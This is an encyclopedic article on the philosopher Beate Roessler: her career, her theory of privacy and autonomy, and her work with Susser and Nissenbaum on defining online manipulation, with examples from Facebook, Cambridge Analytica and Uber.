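# Beate Roessler: career, books and collaborations of a philosopher of privacy and autonomy

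## Education and appointments, from Tübingen to Amsterdam

Beate Roessler (born in Heidelberg in 1958) is a German philosopher who held the chair of ethics and its history at the University of Amsterdam from 2009 to 2025. She became known for her theory of privacy, which she understands as a person's control over access to their decisions, personal information and spaces. Her later books and papers deal with autonomy, the capacity to reflect on how to live and to act on one's own reasons, and with how digital technology affects privacy and autonomy. They include papers on online manipulation with Daniel Susser and Helen Nissenbaum, and a volume on being human in a digital world, edited with Valerie Steeves.

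German publishers and institutions generally print her surname as Rössler, while English-language publishers write Roessler. The author page *Beate Roessler* at Krisis, a Dutch philosophy journal, uses one spelling in the heading and the other in the line below it.

### Studies in Germany and England

The fullest account of Roessler's training is the CV on her University of Amsterdam page, *Prof. dr. B. (Beate) Roessler*. After finishing school in Tübingen in 1976, she studied German literature and Protestant theology at Göttingen. She added philosophy when she moved back to Tübingen in 1979. In 1981 she passed the Staatsexamen, the German state examination for future schoolteachers, in literature and theology. The German National Scholarship Foundation supported her from that year until her doctorate.

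Roessler spent 1982–83 at King's College London, where Peter Winch supervised her. Winch was a leading interpreter of Wittgenstein, best known for arguing that social science cannot explain human action the way physics explains events, because an action makes sense only within rules that people share. In the preface to her published doctoral thesis, *Die Theorie des Verstehens in Sprachanalyse und Hermeneutik* (1990), Roessler traces the idea for the thesis to that year. Her intellectual background was in hermeneutics, the German tradition of thinking about interpretation, and she describes the patient, stubborn questions of the English philosophers of language as a series of shocks.

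In 1983 she began graduate work at the Free University of Berlin, and she spent 1984–85 at New College, Oxford, under Michael Dummett. Dummett, then professor of logic at Oxford, held that a philosophical theory of meaning must be a theory of what speakers know when they understand their language. He became one of her thesis advisers and one of the thesis's two main subjects.

Her supervisor in Berlin was Ernst Tugendhat, who began as a scholar of Husserl and Heidegger and later did a great deal to bring English-language philosophy to Germany. *Phaenomenologie III*, a text from Bielefeld University, quotes a 1970 essay in which Tugendhat calls the analysis of language a reduced hermeneutics, a hermeneutics on the first floor. He thought it still lacked history and a full concept of understanding, and he described hermeneutics proper as living dangerously on the floor above. Roessler's topic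 lies between the two. The Free University awarded her the doctorate on 9 June 1988.

### The thesis on understanding

The thesis aims to explain what it takes to understand an utterance and to contribute to the dispute between analytic philosophy of language and hermeneutics. Roessler considers only understanding the meaning of what someone says, not understanding people or actions. Even this takes different forms. Understanding English is an ability, a case of knowing how, while understanding a particular sentence is knowing that it means such and such, and often also knowing why the speaker said it. A listener may therefore fail to understand in different ways, such as never having met a word, missing its special sense in the context, or mistaking the speaker's intention.

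The first half examines Dummett, who attacks the view that a speaker understands a sentence by knowing what would have to be the case for it to be true. He objects that knowledge of meaning has to show in what speakers can do, which he calls the manifestation requirement. If nobody could ever check a sentence, such as one about a distant day that left no traces, it is hard to see how a speaker could show knowledge of what would make it true. Dummett therefore ties meaning to verification, or what speakers could recognise as establishing the sentence. Roessler works through this argument, with excursions on logical positivism and vagueness, and then criticises the idea that a theory of meaning can do without presuppositions. She argues that listeners have to interpret and construct, relying on background assumptions and context. These rest on what Wittgenstein called forms of life, the shared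 practices in which words have a use.

The second half turns to Friedrich Schleiermacher (1768–1834), the Protestant theologian whose lectures founded modern hermeneutics. Schleiermacher distinguished a grammatical side of interpretation, which works from the shared language, from a psychological side, which works from the individual speaker. Roessler reads his hermeneutics as a semantics, which lets her treat him and Dummett as answering the same question. Much of the comparison depends on that reading, and she grants in the introduction that joining the two approaches is not an obvious step. She then takes up Hans-Georg Gadamer, the main hermeneutic philosopher of the twentieth century, and closes with elements of a general theory of understanding.

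Few people were in a position to attempt this. In *Von der Kunstlehre des Verstehens zur radikalen Interpretation*, Geert Keil doubts that a deep conflict of method separates hermeneutics from the English-language theory of interpretation. He attributes the gap mainly to the accident that hardly any theorists of understanding know both literatures well. Roessler had learned the hermeneutic literature at German universities and the English-language literature from Winch and Dummett in person.

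### First posts, and a book on quotas

Her appointments, going by the Amsterdam CV except where the records differ, ran as follows.

| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| September 1988 – November 1989 | Personal assistant to the president of the University of Marburg |
| December 1989 – August 1994 | Assistant professor of philosophy, Free University of Berlin |
| September 1994 – March 1997 | Assistant professor of political theory and the history of ideas, University of Bremen |
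| April 1997 – August 2009 | Associate professor of philosophy, University of Amsterdam |
| 2003 or 2004 – 2010 | Socrates professor, Leiden University |
| August 2009 – January 2025 | Chair of ethics and its history, University of Amsterdam |

The thesis is in the philosophy of language and has no chapter on ethics or politics. She first published in practical ethics during her Berlin assistantship. In 1993 she edited *Quotierung und Gerechtigkeit* ("Quotas and Justice"), a volume on a controversy in moral philosophy. The Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin's *Beate Rössler, Dr. phil* also lists her overview of the debate from that year.

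In 2012 Roessler restated the case for quotas for women in an essay in the German monthly *Merkur*, which appeared in English two years later as *Desperately seeking women*. She starts from a definition by the philosopher Thomas Nagel. If a society grants everyone formally equal chances, but well-paid positions still correlate markedly with a trait irrelevant to the work, such as gender, one has to assume that the society's structures favour discrimination. Germany fitted this description, with women holding 3.2 per cent of the boardroom seats in the 200 largest companies.

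The classical objection to a quota is that it violates the rights of the man who loses the job. Roessler answers that nobody has a right to a particular job. Everyone has a right to be treated as an equal, with the same consideration and respect, but this differs from a right to equal treatment. If one child gets a plaster cast for a broken leg, the child's friend has no claim to a cast too. She argues that a democracy may likewise treat applicants differently to correct an evident injustice without ranking anyone lower.

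This reply is strongest for the quotas German politicians were actually discussing, which prefer a woman only when the candidates are equally qualified. Roessler thinks there is also a moral argument for a tougher version, under which a woman need only meet a minimum standard. Under that version, a rejected man with a better record could reasonably ask why it counted for so little. She does not pursue the matter, because nobody was proposing such a law any longer.

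Her empirical case rests largely on Norway, which in 2003 gave listed companies five years to fill at least 40 per cent of their board seats with women. The number of women on boards rose from around 200 in 2001 to over 1,000 in 2011. German companies had signed voluntary agreements in 2001, and hardly anything changed. This is decent evidence that binding rules change who sits on boards, but weaker evidence about working life at lower levels, and Roessler herself calls a boardroom quota a modest beginning. She also borrows the MIT philosopher Sally Haslanger's argument that stereotypes about women begin to shift only once women make up about a third of a group, so appointing one woman at a time leaves them in place.

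### The habilitation and two chairs

Roessler had been teaching in Amsterdam for four years when she completed her habilitation at Bremen on 14 June 2001. The habilitation is a German qualification above the doctorate that scholars earn with a second major work, examined by a faculty, and it traditionally opened the way to a professorship. Hers was on the value of privacy, and the resulting book won the Amsterdam School for Cultural Analysis's award for the best academic publication of 2001.

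Roessler next became Socrates professor for philosophical anthropology and the foundations of humanism at Leiden. The Socrates Foundation, which is associated with the Dutch humanist association, pays for such chairs at several universities. Wissenburg's *Socrates Professorship* describes the one at Wageningen as an honorary professorship of four hours a week for five years, with an option to extend. Roessler's was presumably on a similar scale, since she kept her job in Amsterdam. Leiden University's *Annemie Halsema appointed professor by special appointment* (2021) includes a later holder's explanation of the chair's subject. Philosophical anthropology is the study of what human beings are, and in Halsema's version people shape themselves and their conditions, so there is no fixed human essence. Humanism adds that they are responsible for how they do it. The foundation wants its professors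 to bring this perspective to current social problems.

The records differ on the starting date. The summary at the top of Roessler's Amsterdam page gives 2003, but the CV further down gives April 2004, and Academia Europaea's *Beate Roessler* also gives 2004. She may have been appointed in 2003 and started in 2004.

In August 2009 she moved up to a full professorship in Amsterdam's Faculty of Humanities. The chair's Dutch title translates as "philosophy, in particular ethics and its history". She also headed the Philosophy and Public Affairs group, the department's ethics and political philosophy unit. The doctoral theses listed on her university page cover topics such as civil disobedience, the right to privacy, gender categories and commercial health apps.

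New Dutch professors give a public inaugural lecture, often some time after taking up the post. Roessler gave hers on 2 July 2010 and published it as *Over autonomie en rechtvaardigheid* (2010), "On autonomy and justice". The title combines the theme of the quotas volume, justice, with that of her next monograph, autonomy.

### Fellowships, journals and academies

Her longest fellowship was at the Wissenschaftskolleg in Berlin, an institute for advanced study, from October 2003 to July 2004. Her project there compared three ways of criticising a society. The first is to construct principles of justice and measure institutions against them, as John Rawls did in the tradition of Kant. The second, which Jürgen Habermas took over from Hegel and Marx, is to reconstruct norms that a society already contains. The third, which goes back to Nietzsche and was also used by Michel Foucault and Judith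 Butler, is to show how things that look natural came about historically. Roessler hoped to combine elements of all three.

At a colloquium in June 2004, Roessler said that Marx knew whose experience of oppression a critic should speak for, the proletariat's, but that later critics have lost that certainty. They could appeal directly to what people suffer, but if a society systematically distorts experience, people may be wrong about their own situation, and their testimony cannot settle the matter. They could instead appeal to norms that hold independently of anyone's experience, but they would risk losing touch with the people concerned. Roessler looked for a model that would base criticism in society itself while accepting that experience can mislead. Her remark in the quotas essay that women sometimes adjust their wishes to what they can get, like the fox with the sour grapes, describes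 a small instance of the same problem.

Roessler later spent shorter periods at Macquarie University in Sydney (2011), Melbourne Law School (2015), New York University (2017) and, as Bok Fellow, the University of Pennsylvania's law school (2023). Her time at two law schools suggests that her work on privacy had drawn interest outside philosophy.

She sat on the editorial committee of *Philosophical Explorations* from 2000 to 2009, joined the *European Journal of Philosophy*'s committee in 2009, and has been on the board of the *Privacy Studies Journal* since 2020. She also joined the advisory board of the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt, the historic home of critical theory. In 2008 she edited a volume on the morality of personal relationships with Axel Honneth, a philosopher in that tradition. A handbook of political and social philosophy that she co-edited with Stefan Gosepath,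 among others, came out the same year. She had thanked Gosepath in the preface to her thesis as one of her Berlin friends.

Roessler is an elected member of three academies. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected her in 2022, and its page *Beate Roessler* describes work ranging from theories of freedom to the ethics of technology and feminist theory. Her Amsterdam page gives conflicting years for the other two elections. It lists the Göttingen Academy of Sciences and Humanities under both 2016 and 2019, and Academia Europaea's record supports 2016. It lists Academia Europaea under both 2022 and 2023, and that academy's own record gives 2023, which is probably correct.

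### Retirement and the farewell lecture

Roessler's chair at the University of Amsterdam formally ended on 5 January 2025, according to her entry in the university's register of professors. On 31 January, she gave a talk titled *Privatheit, gender und die Macht (in) der Öffentlichkeit* ("Privacy, gender and power in the public sphere") at the Max Planck Institute for Comparative and International Private Law in Hamburg. She gave her farewell lecture on 27 June. The programme for Maastricht University's *Autonomy and Self-Knowledge* lists her as the speaker on 20 April 2026.

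Her colleagues organized a two-day workshop for the farewell, *Feminist Philosophy, Now and Then*. Speakers included the political theorist Anne Phillips and Catriona Mackenzie, a philosopher from Sydney who spoke on personal relationships under oppression. Roessler closed the workshop with *The private and the public* (2025), a lecture on women, bodies and social justice.

The lecture starts from an executive order of 20 January 2025 in which Donald Trump made it US policy to recognise two sexes, male and female, and declared them unchangeable. Without taking up the biology, Roessler asks why it matters so much, in the present political climate, to insist on two opposite sexes. Her answer is that the insistence makes the traditional roles of men and women look like facts of nature that need no defence, and pushes aside everyone who does not fit the scheme. This suits the far-right populist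 picture of gender, in which each sex has its own social place. She argues that the return of these roles also brings back the old bourgeois order, with a private sphere of home and family, a public sphere of work and politics, and a division of labour between the sexes along the same line.

Roessler's argument is about how a particular political movement uses the definition of two sexes, so biological evidence for or against two sexes would not decide it. The weak point, if there is one, is the link between the definition and the social programme. A person can believe that there are exactly two sexes without concluding anything about who should stay at home with the children. Roessler therefore needs to show that the movement also wants the old roles back, and she points to the power relations and the political, cultural and economic interests behind the talk of biology. She argues against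 that programme and for a different conception of the private and the public, and for an idea of social justice that reaches beyond the two separate spheres.

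## Privacy, autonomy and the first writing on digital technology

The distinction between private and public in Roessler's farewell lecture goes back to her habilitation, published as *Der Wert des Privaten* in 2001 and in English as *The Value of Privacy* in 2005. In the book, she examines why people value privacy and whether they are right to. She argues that nobody can lead an autonomous life without privacy.

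### Control over access

People call many things private, including their religion, medical records, clothes, occupation and home. In *The Value of Privacy* (2007), a short essay that shares the book's title and much of its argument, Roessler argues that these all involve control over access, which a person must have both the ability and the right to exercise. Access can be literal, as when somebody enters a flat or opens a file. It can also mean having a say in a decision, as when parents expect to approve their daughter's choice of church.

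Roessler divides privacy into three dimensions. Decisional privacy concerns a person's decisions and way of life, informational privacy concerns what others know about the person, and local privacy concerns the person's home and other spaces. Roessler thinks these dimensions cover every problem of privacy.

Abortion, one of the book's cases, shows how the dimensions fit together. In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the US Supreme Court based a woman's right to end a pregnancy on a right to privacy. In *Three Dimensions of Privacy*, Roessler (2018) says the ruling played a decisive part in making decisional privacy a topic of its own. The decision whether to have a child shapes who a woman will be and how she will live, so others must not interfere with it.

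Informational and local privacy also matter to this woman. Suppose her employer obtains her medical history, one of Roessler's own examples of a violation. The employer has not interfered with her decision, but she no longer controls what the employer knows, so she cannot judge how to present herself at work. She also needs somewhere to think, alone or with a person she trusts, before she decides. Roessler holds that people can make such important decisions only in protected surroundings, which a home of one's own can provide.

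The Supreme Court overruled *Roe* in 2022, but this does not affect Roessler's argument, which is about what an autonomous life requires rather than the contents of the US constitution.

Decisional privacy also applies in public places. What a woman wears on a tram is none of the other passengers' business, even though they can all see it, and they owe her a certain reserve. Roessler therefore thinks it is a serious mistake to think of privacy only as a place.

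Roessler connects privacy to autonomy through freedom. The law in a liberal democracy guarantees people many freedoms, but they can have these freedoms and still be unable to use them to live as they want. To live autonomously and take responsibility for how they live, they need real options, close relationships in which they can learn to decide for themselves, and a society that respects their decisions. They also need privacy, because without it others can interfere with their plans, watch them and walk in on them.

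The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1975 that the right to privacy is a bundle of other rights, mainly property rights and rights over one's own person. On this view, reading someone's diary without asking violates their right to their property, and the word "privacy" adds nothing. Roessler (2017), in *Privacy as a Human Right*, follows an early reply by Thomas Scanlon, who pointed to a common interest in being free from certain kinds of intrusion. She adds that people have this interest because they want to live autonomously. A common foundation is useful in practice because, when technology or customs change, a society needs to know what the old rules were for before it can write new ones.

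Roessler grants that this is not enough to refute Thomson. Thomson could accept that all the rights in the bundle serve autonomy and still deny that there is a separate right to privacy, since property serves autonomy too. In their entry on privacy for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2023), Roessler and the American philosopher Judith Wagner DeCew write that the concept has no single history, because the rules that protect privacy grew out of concerns in different political and social areas.

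### The feminist objection

More damagingly, feminist critics argued that men could do as they pleased in the home, the traditional private sphere. A right that kept the state out of the home therefore also kept it from intervening in domestic violence and an unjust division of work. Some feminists concluded that the distinction between private and public should be abandoned entirely.

Roessler accepts the criticism but rejects the conclusion. In *Der Wert des Privaten*, a longer German version of the 2007 essay, she separates two ideas that liberals had treated as one. The "quasi-natural" idea is that the home naturally belongs to women and public life to men, a division she attacked again in her farewell lecture. It contradicts the principles of liberal democracy, so a liberal cannot defend it. The "legal-conventional" idea, which comes from people's rights to freedom, is that everyone,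 male or female, should have areas of life in which to follow their own decisions without interference from the state or society. Law and convention set the boundaries of these areas, and people can renegotiate them.

In the book, Roessler finds both ideas in Locke, Mill and Rawls. She wants to keep the legal-conventional one. Rejecting both would also remove the protection women need to make their own decisions, including those about their bodies, and to be safe from sexual harassment.

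On Roessler's account, a violent husband cannot appeal to privacy, because privacy exists to protect the equal freedom of everyone in the household and he is destroying his wife's. Her account also makes the family subject to questions of justice. This seems right in principle, but police and social workers often learn of violence only by entering homes, and any rule that lets them in will sometimes expose people who have done nothing wrong. Roessler's principle implies that each person's freedom counts equally, but it does not specify how much suspicion should be enough to justify entry.

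She pursued these questions in *Privacies* (2004), a volume she edited with essays by 13 scholars from law, philosophy, political theory and film studies. According to Goodall's *Theorising the Private Sphere* (2005), it grew out of a 1999 conference at the Amsterdam School for Cultural Analysis. Roessler's essay reviews the feminist critique of the liberal tradition. In her introduction, she names the reach of information technology as one of the developments that have revived old questions about privacy.

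### Cameras, passports and *Big Brother*

Surveillance technology was part of Roessler's work on privacy from the start. *The Value of Privacy* has a section on the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where a guard could see every inmate but no inmate could tell when the guard was looking. She wrote the first version of the 2007 essay for a 2003 book on freedom in a networked world. Her University of Amsterdam publication list also includes articles on the right to anonymity (2005) and the "glass society" (2009).

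The 2007 version appeared with Ars Electronica, a festival of art and technology in Linz. In *Goodbye Privacy Symposium*, Zwerger and Medosch announced that year's discussions by asking whether the new enthusiasm for openness was preparing the way for abuses of power behind the scenes. One session was titled "No Privacy – No Autonomy!"

According to Roessler, customs and laws usually settle what people may know about one another, and people ask what these rules are for only when the rules no longer fit. She thought privacy had become an urgent subject because three developments had made the existing rules outdated: the anti-terror laws after 11 September 2001, new information technology, and television programmes such as *Big Brother*, whose contestants lived in front of cameras around the clock.

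She then raises the objection to her own theory that someone who is secretly watched still does everything they meant to do, and so seems to have lost no freedom. Her answer in the German version uses a scene from John Barth's novel *The End of the Road*. Joe Morgan, who prides himself on his intellect and self-control, thinks he is alone at home. He marches about the room shouting orders to imaginary troops, while his partner watches through the window in horror. Morgan does this only because he believes that nobody can see him. He wants to decide for himself how he appears to others, and here he has decided on a false assumption. Roessler concludes that his behaviour was only apparently self-determined.

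A hidden camera in a shopping street has the same effect. Shoppers expect other people to see them, but they do not expect a recording that someone can replay, analyse and pass on.

A false assumption alone does not make someone less autonomous, though. Someone who takes an umbrella because of a wrong weather forecast is still just as autonomous. Morgan's case is different because other people have taken over his decision about who gets to see him. The argument therefore also covers a man who would have marched about in front of an audience anyway. He has lost little control over his behaviour, but the watchers have still ignored his right to choose who sees him.

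Roessler thinks telling people about the camera helps little, because they then have to adapt to it, which also keeps them from acting freely. She distinguishes a cognitive asymmetry, in which only the watchers know about the watching, from a volitional asymmetry, in which only the watchers want it.

| Case | Do those on camera know? | Do they want it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden street camera | No | Presumably not |
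| Visible camera in a shop | Yes | Often not |
| *Big Brother* | Yes | Yes |

This distinction makes Roessler more lenient about *Big Brother* than many critics were, because the contestants know what they are doing and want to do it. She finds the programme tasteless and endlessly boring but would not ban it. She also declines to adopt Theodor Adorno's view that television makes people stupid, because it implies that only social critics can think for themselves.

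She criticises biometric passports much more strongly. A larger store of data is easier to misuse, even if a citizen doesn't care whether a passport lists the shape of the iris as well as the colour of the eyes. A state that collects such data also presents itself as one that can have, and wants, unlimited access to its citizens. A government that restricts freedom needs both a weighty reason, such as preventing terrorism, and a measure that works. Roessler doubted that the new measures worked, but the essay offers no data for this empirical claim.

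Individuals as well as governments threatened privacy. Shop owners could now watch customers, parents could watch babysitters, and hackers could watch anyone on the internet. Roessler calls this power egalitarian because almost anybody can use it. It is not always harmful. A bystander's video helped expose the Los Angeles police officers who beat Rodney King, although it also violated the informational privacy of the people in it.

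### Privacy between people

All of this concerns what privacy does for the individual. An opponent could reply that one person's interest in privacy should give way when the security of millions is at stake. Roessler and Dorota Mokrosinska help answer this objection by arguing that privacy is valuable to more than the individual.

Mokrosinska is a political philosopher and now professor of practical philosophy at Leiden. She took her doctorate at the University of Amsterdam, and her dissertation won a national prize in 2008. Leiden University's page *Dorota Mokrosinska* lists books on political obligation and on state secrecy in democracies. Her name first appears on Roessler's publication list in 2012, as a collaborator on a German article about the social dimensions of privacy. She and Roessler published the article *Privacy and Social Interaction* in 2013 and edited the volume *Social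 Dimensions of Privacy* in 2015.

Their central claim is that privacy protects people within relationships, and that these relationships would be impossible without it. People keep their relationships distinct partly by choosing what to tell each person. A patient tells a doctor things that an employer should not hear, and friends confide in each other on the understanding that neither will tell anyone else. If everyone knew everything about everyone else, nobody could relate differently to friends and colleagues. Privacy protects a friendship from outsiders and also lets each friend keep some things from the other.

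The claim of impossibility is plausible if it means that every society needs some privacy rules, though these differ greatly between cultures. Roessler had already written in 2007 that privacy rules also govern which knowledge people show. Even in a small village, where people know nearly everything about their neighbours and still have friends, they are often careful about what they mention.

If the claim holds, a government weighing privacy against security should count the damage to friendships, medical care and working life as well as the discomfort of the person under surveillance. Contributors to the 2015 volume applied the social approach to particular fields. According to Leiden University's *Social Dimensions of Privacy* (2015), legal scholars and political theorists compared European and American regulation, sociologists studied surveillance and social network sites, and philosophers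 discussed health care and markets in data.

Roessler was writing about online life in the same period. In February 2013 she published *Self-knowledge through numbers*, on autonomy, identity and lifelogs, digital records people keep of their own lives. Later that year, in the journal Krisis, she asked whether social network sites change our conception of friendship, and she returned to the subject in 2015 in *What is there to lose?* Her theory suggests that such sites are a hard case because a post may reach a close friend, a cousin and a manager at once, so the writer can no longer present herself differently to each.

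### Should personal data be for sale?

In her own chapter in the 2015 volume, *Should personal data be a tradable good?*, Roessler discusses the moral limits of markets in privacy. The question is difficult for her theory because, if privacy is control over access, a person who knowingly sells her data seems to be exercising her privacy rather than losing it. Forbidding the sale would then override the autonomy that privacy is supposed to protect.

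In the 2007 essay, she had described the problem of people giving up privacy whenever the benefits seemed worth it, for instance by accepting cookies or shopping online. Some treated privacy as something to bargain with. She observed that people often gave it up grudgingly, because they wanted the convenience. This grudging consent is real, but weaker than a *Big Brother* contestant's.

Roessler's larger worry was that people who routinely give up their privacy may come to see themselves differently, caring less about privacy and then about autonomy. That would also harm democracy, which depends on citizens who want to govern their own lives. Her worry about these wider effects is the better argument for limiting the market, because one person's consent cannot justify harm to everybody. But it depends on a prediction about how people change, and many who trade data for convenience may still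 want to run their own lives.

### Surveillance after Snowden

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much data American and British intelligence services were collecting on ordinary people. In 2014 Roessler signed *Academics Against Mass Surveillance*, a public online statement she wrote with van Eijk, Zuiderveen Borgesius and other colleagues. She was also a founding member of the Amsterdam Platform for Privacy Research, a group at her university.

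*Wie wir uns regieren* ("How we govern ourselves"), her 2016 essay on the subject, appeared in WestEnd, a German journal of social research. Its subtitle refers to the social dimensions of privacy in the post-Snowden era. In the 2018 restatement of her theory, she gives two reasons why mass surveillance is a political matter. First, a state that monitors everyone treats every citizen as potentially guilty and so endangers the presumption of innocence, an argument she credits to her 2013 work with Mokrosinska. Second, democracy relies on citizens who value their autonomy, in public as well as in private, so a threat to privacy is always also a threat to democracy.

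The link to the presumption of innocence is fairly direct, because police normally need some suspicion before they investigate a person. The link to democracy is looser, and Roessler says the exact relation between privacy and democracy still needs systematic work.

### Autonomy in daily life

Roessler's theory holds that privacy protects autonomy, so it depends on its account of autonomy. She wrote a book on that subject, *Autonomie* (2017), which appeared in English in 2021 as *Autonomy: An Essay on the Life Well-Lived*. It is about the tension between the autonomy that people in Western liberal societies take for granted and the many things in their daily lives that get in its way.

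*Autonomy and Its Social Contexts* (2025), the University of Ottawa's announcement of a lecture Roessler gave, lists everyday decisions that society expects people to make for themselves, such as which car insurance to buy, how to design a kitchen and which medical treatment to have. Some obstacles to autonomy are structural, such as sexism and racism, and others are personal, such as alienation or a lack of self-knowledge. Someone who does not know what she wants cannot easily act on her own reasons, however many options she has.

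Roessler neither concludes that autonomy is an illusion nor lowers the standard until whatever people do under their circumstances counts as autonomous. She wants a concept that ordinary people can live up to, but if it simply followed their circumstances, nobody could use it to criticise them. The women in her quotas essay who adjust their wishes to what they can get would then count as fully autonomous. On her account, autonomy is therefore something people often have to strive for and achieve to different degrees.

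In an interview with Der Tagesspiegel, Roessler says that only people who determine their own lives live meaningfully, and that we are never autonomous by ourselves. On her definition, a woman who is content in the religion and village she was born into can live autonomously, provided she can give herself reasons for living that way and does not merely carry on. But some people do merely carry on, looking after children or sick parents without ever asking how they want to live. It seems harsh to say that their lives lack meaning, even if they lack autonomy.

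## Online manipulation: the work with Daniel Susser and Helen Nissenbaum

Roessler was a visiting professor at New York University from January to June 2017, the year *Autonomie* appeared. By 2018 she was working with two scholars in the United States, Daniel Susser and Helen Nissenbaum, on a threat to autonomy, the use of personal data to steer people's decisions without their noticing. Susser, a philosopher by training, then taught at Pennsylvania State University's college of information sciences. Nissenbaum, of Cornell Tech in New York City, had become known for the view that privacy depends on context. On this view, a doctor may properly pass a diagnosis to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer. Both wrote chapters for the 2025 volume on being human.

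A joint paper by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum won a best paper award at the Privacy Law Scholars Conference in Washington in June 2018, according to Roessler's University of Amsterdam CV. The three published two articles in 2019. *Online Manipulation*, in a law journal, sets out their full theory, and *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* is a shorter version for policymakers.

They wrote when the public was angry about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had used Facebook data to profile voters. Many people were accusing technology companies of manipulation, but few explained how it differed from persuasion. Some scholars had proposed much broader concepts, such as Shoshana Zuboff's "surveillance capitalism", but Roessler, Susser and Nissenbaum thought these too general and wanted a definition that would identify particular abuses.

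### What counts as manipulation

On their definition, manipulating someone means intentionally and covertly influencing that person's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how the person decides.

Roessler, Susser and Nissenbaum call an influence covert if its target is unaware of it and could not easily discover it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had objected that covertness is hard to define, because nobody understands everything that affects their choices. For example, it is unclear whether a government that puts shocking pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology behind them. They answer that people get by on reliable assumptions, and that smokers can tell roughly why the pictures are there and how they work. But if it came out that the alcohol industry had paid officials to print the pictures so that people would drink instead of smoking, smokers would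 rightly feel manipulated.

The influencer must also intend to conceal the influence. People know and accept that they are unaware of many causes of their behaviour, but they do not expect someone else to be secretly meddling.

The weaknesses, which Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum call decision-making vulnerabilities, include biases that nearly everyone shares, such as judging a price by the first number one hears, as well as one person's particular fears, habits or debts. Targeting means fitting the influence to the person. In the longer article, they treat exploitation and targeting as the usual means of manipulation, and only hiddenness as strictly necessary. Someone could manipulate a whole population in the same way, but closely targeted influence is likely to work better and is therefore more worrying.

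Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum distinguish manipulation from other kinds of influence with the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales staff to work late. If she argues that summer evenings bring more customers and more commission, or offers overtime pay, she is persuading them. If she threatens to sack anyone who refuses, she is coercing them, because she leaves them only one acceptable option. In both cases she acts openly, and her staff can explain afterwards why they stayed. If she makes the threat but has no power to sack anybody, she is deceiving them, and Roessler and her co-authors count nearly all deception as manipulation.

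On this account, manipulation doesn't require a lie. A man who casually mentions something his partner feels guilty about, to wear her down in an unrelated argument, manipulates her without saying anything false. Manipulation also doesn't have to lead to a bad decision. Suppose a woman plans an evening of martinis, although she agrees that she shouldn't drink. Her friends know that she worries about her weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them, and she stays sober. They have manipulated her into a decision that she herself thinks is better. Friends who openly parade martinis in front of her are only tempting her.

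Nudges are harder to classify. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler use the word for changes to the setting of a choice that steer people without forbidding anything or significantly changing their incentives. Some nudges, such as nutrition labels, are open and help people think. Thaler and Sunstein's best-known example is a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level and less healthy food elsewhere. Susser and colleagues find this plausibly manipulative because it is designed to influence diners without their awareness and makes use of a bias. The cafeteria does not target anyone, since every diner faces the same shelves. Even if the arrangement is manipulative, and therefore does some harm, its benefit to health may justify it.

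### Insecure teenagers on Facebook

In May 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook strategy document. According to the report, Facebook could monitor posts, pictures and other activity to detect when users as young as fourteen felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure", and advertisers could use this to reach them then.

Advertising of this kind would meet every part of the definition. The advertiser would deliberately choose the moment, targeting one teenager and exploiting a low mood. The teenager would see the advertisement but probably not know why it had appeared just then, and could not easily find out. Susser and colleagues call the practice manipulative "beyond any doubt".

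Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum add that the only question is whether Facebook engaged in it, which the company denied. Facebook called the report misleading and said its analysis was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, not to target advertisements. The three point out that Facebook did not deny having the ability. The case therefore illustrates the definition well, but it is weak evidence that anyone manipulated teenagers in this way.

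Manipulation has happened only if the influence worked, so it is hard to prove that a company manipulated a given person, even when the company admits to its method. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum therefore mostly discuss manipulative practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. They apply this test to Facebook, Cambridge Analytica and Uber.

| Practice | Weakness it exploits | Hidden? | The authors' verdict |
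|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook: advertisements timed to teenagers' low moments | Insecurity | Yes | Manipulative, if it happened |
| Cambridge Analytica: messages fitted to voters' personalities | Individual fears and traits | Yes | Manipulative, with unknown effect |
| Uber: maps that mix current with predicted demand | Drivers' incomplete information | Yes | Manipulative |
| Uber: offering the next ride before the current one ends | The need for time to decide | No | Not obviously manipulative |
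| Uber: reminders that an earnings goal is close | The wish to reach goals | No | Not manipulative |

Uber's reminders to drivers show how narrow this definition of manipulation is. A driver who tries to log off may read that another $10 would bring the day's earnings to $330. The figure is arbitrary and the message plays on a well-known weakness, but the driver can see what Uber wants. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would worry about manipulation if Uber secretly used a driver's unpaid bills to time such messages.

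### Why technology helps manipulators

In 1978 the philosopher Joel Rudinow observed that people conceal their weaknesses, even from themselves. As a result, few would-be manipulators know anyone well enough to exploit a weakness, and most have to lie instead. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue that information technology has removed this limit.

Firms that record what people buy, read and click on can work out what tempts or worries them, and can fill gaps in the record from what they know about similar people. Posting less offers little protection. A few hundred thousand Facebook users took the personality quiz that supplied Cambridge Analytica, but the app also collected data from their friends' accounts, perhaps 87 million in all. This is another reason, besides those Roessler had given with Mokrosinska, to treat privacy as a social matter.

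Digital platforms then make it easy to use this knowledge. A billboard shows every passing driver the same picture, but an app can show each user something different, send a notification at a chosen moment and adjust the next message to the user's response. Because this is automated, a company can do it to millions of people at once. Users also stop noticing familiar technology. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum compare it to a pair of glasses, which people look through and forget they are wearing.

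These are good reasons to think that manipulation has become easier and cheaper. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum also suggest that people are now more manipulated than before, but their evidence for this is weaker. They cite an experiment by Matz and colleagues in which advertisements tailored to people's personalities influenced what they clicked on and bought. They grant that nobody knows how much Cambridge Analytica affected the 2016 US election, yet they call it incontrovertible that its methods worked "at some level". That claim is too confident, because the main witnesses for the company's methods were its own salesmen and a whistleblower.

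### The harm to autonomy

Earlier critics of targeted advertising worried mainly that people would buy things they did not need or pay too much for them. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum share this worry but think these problems result from a deeper harm to autonomy. Their idea of autonomy, like the one in Roessler's book, is something ordinary people can achieve without reflecting on every step.

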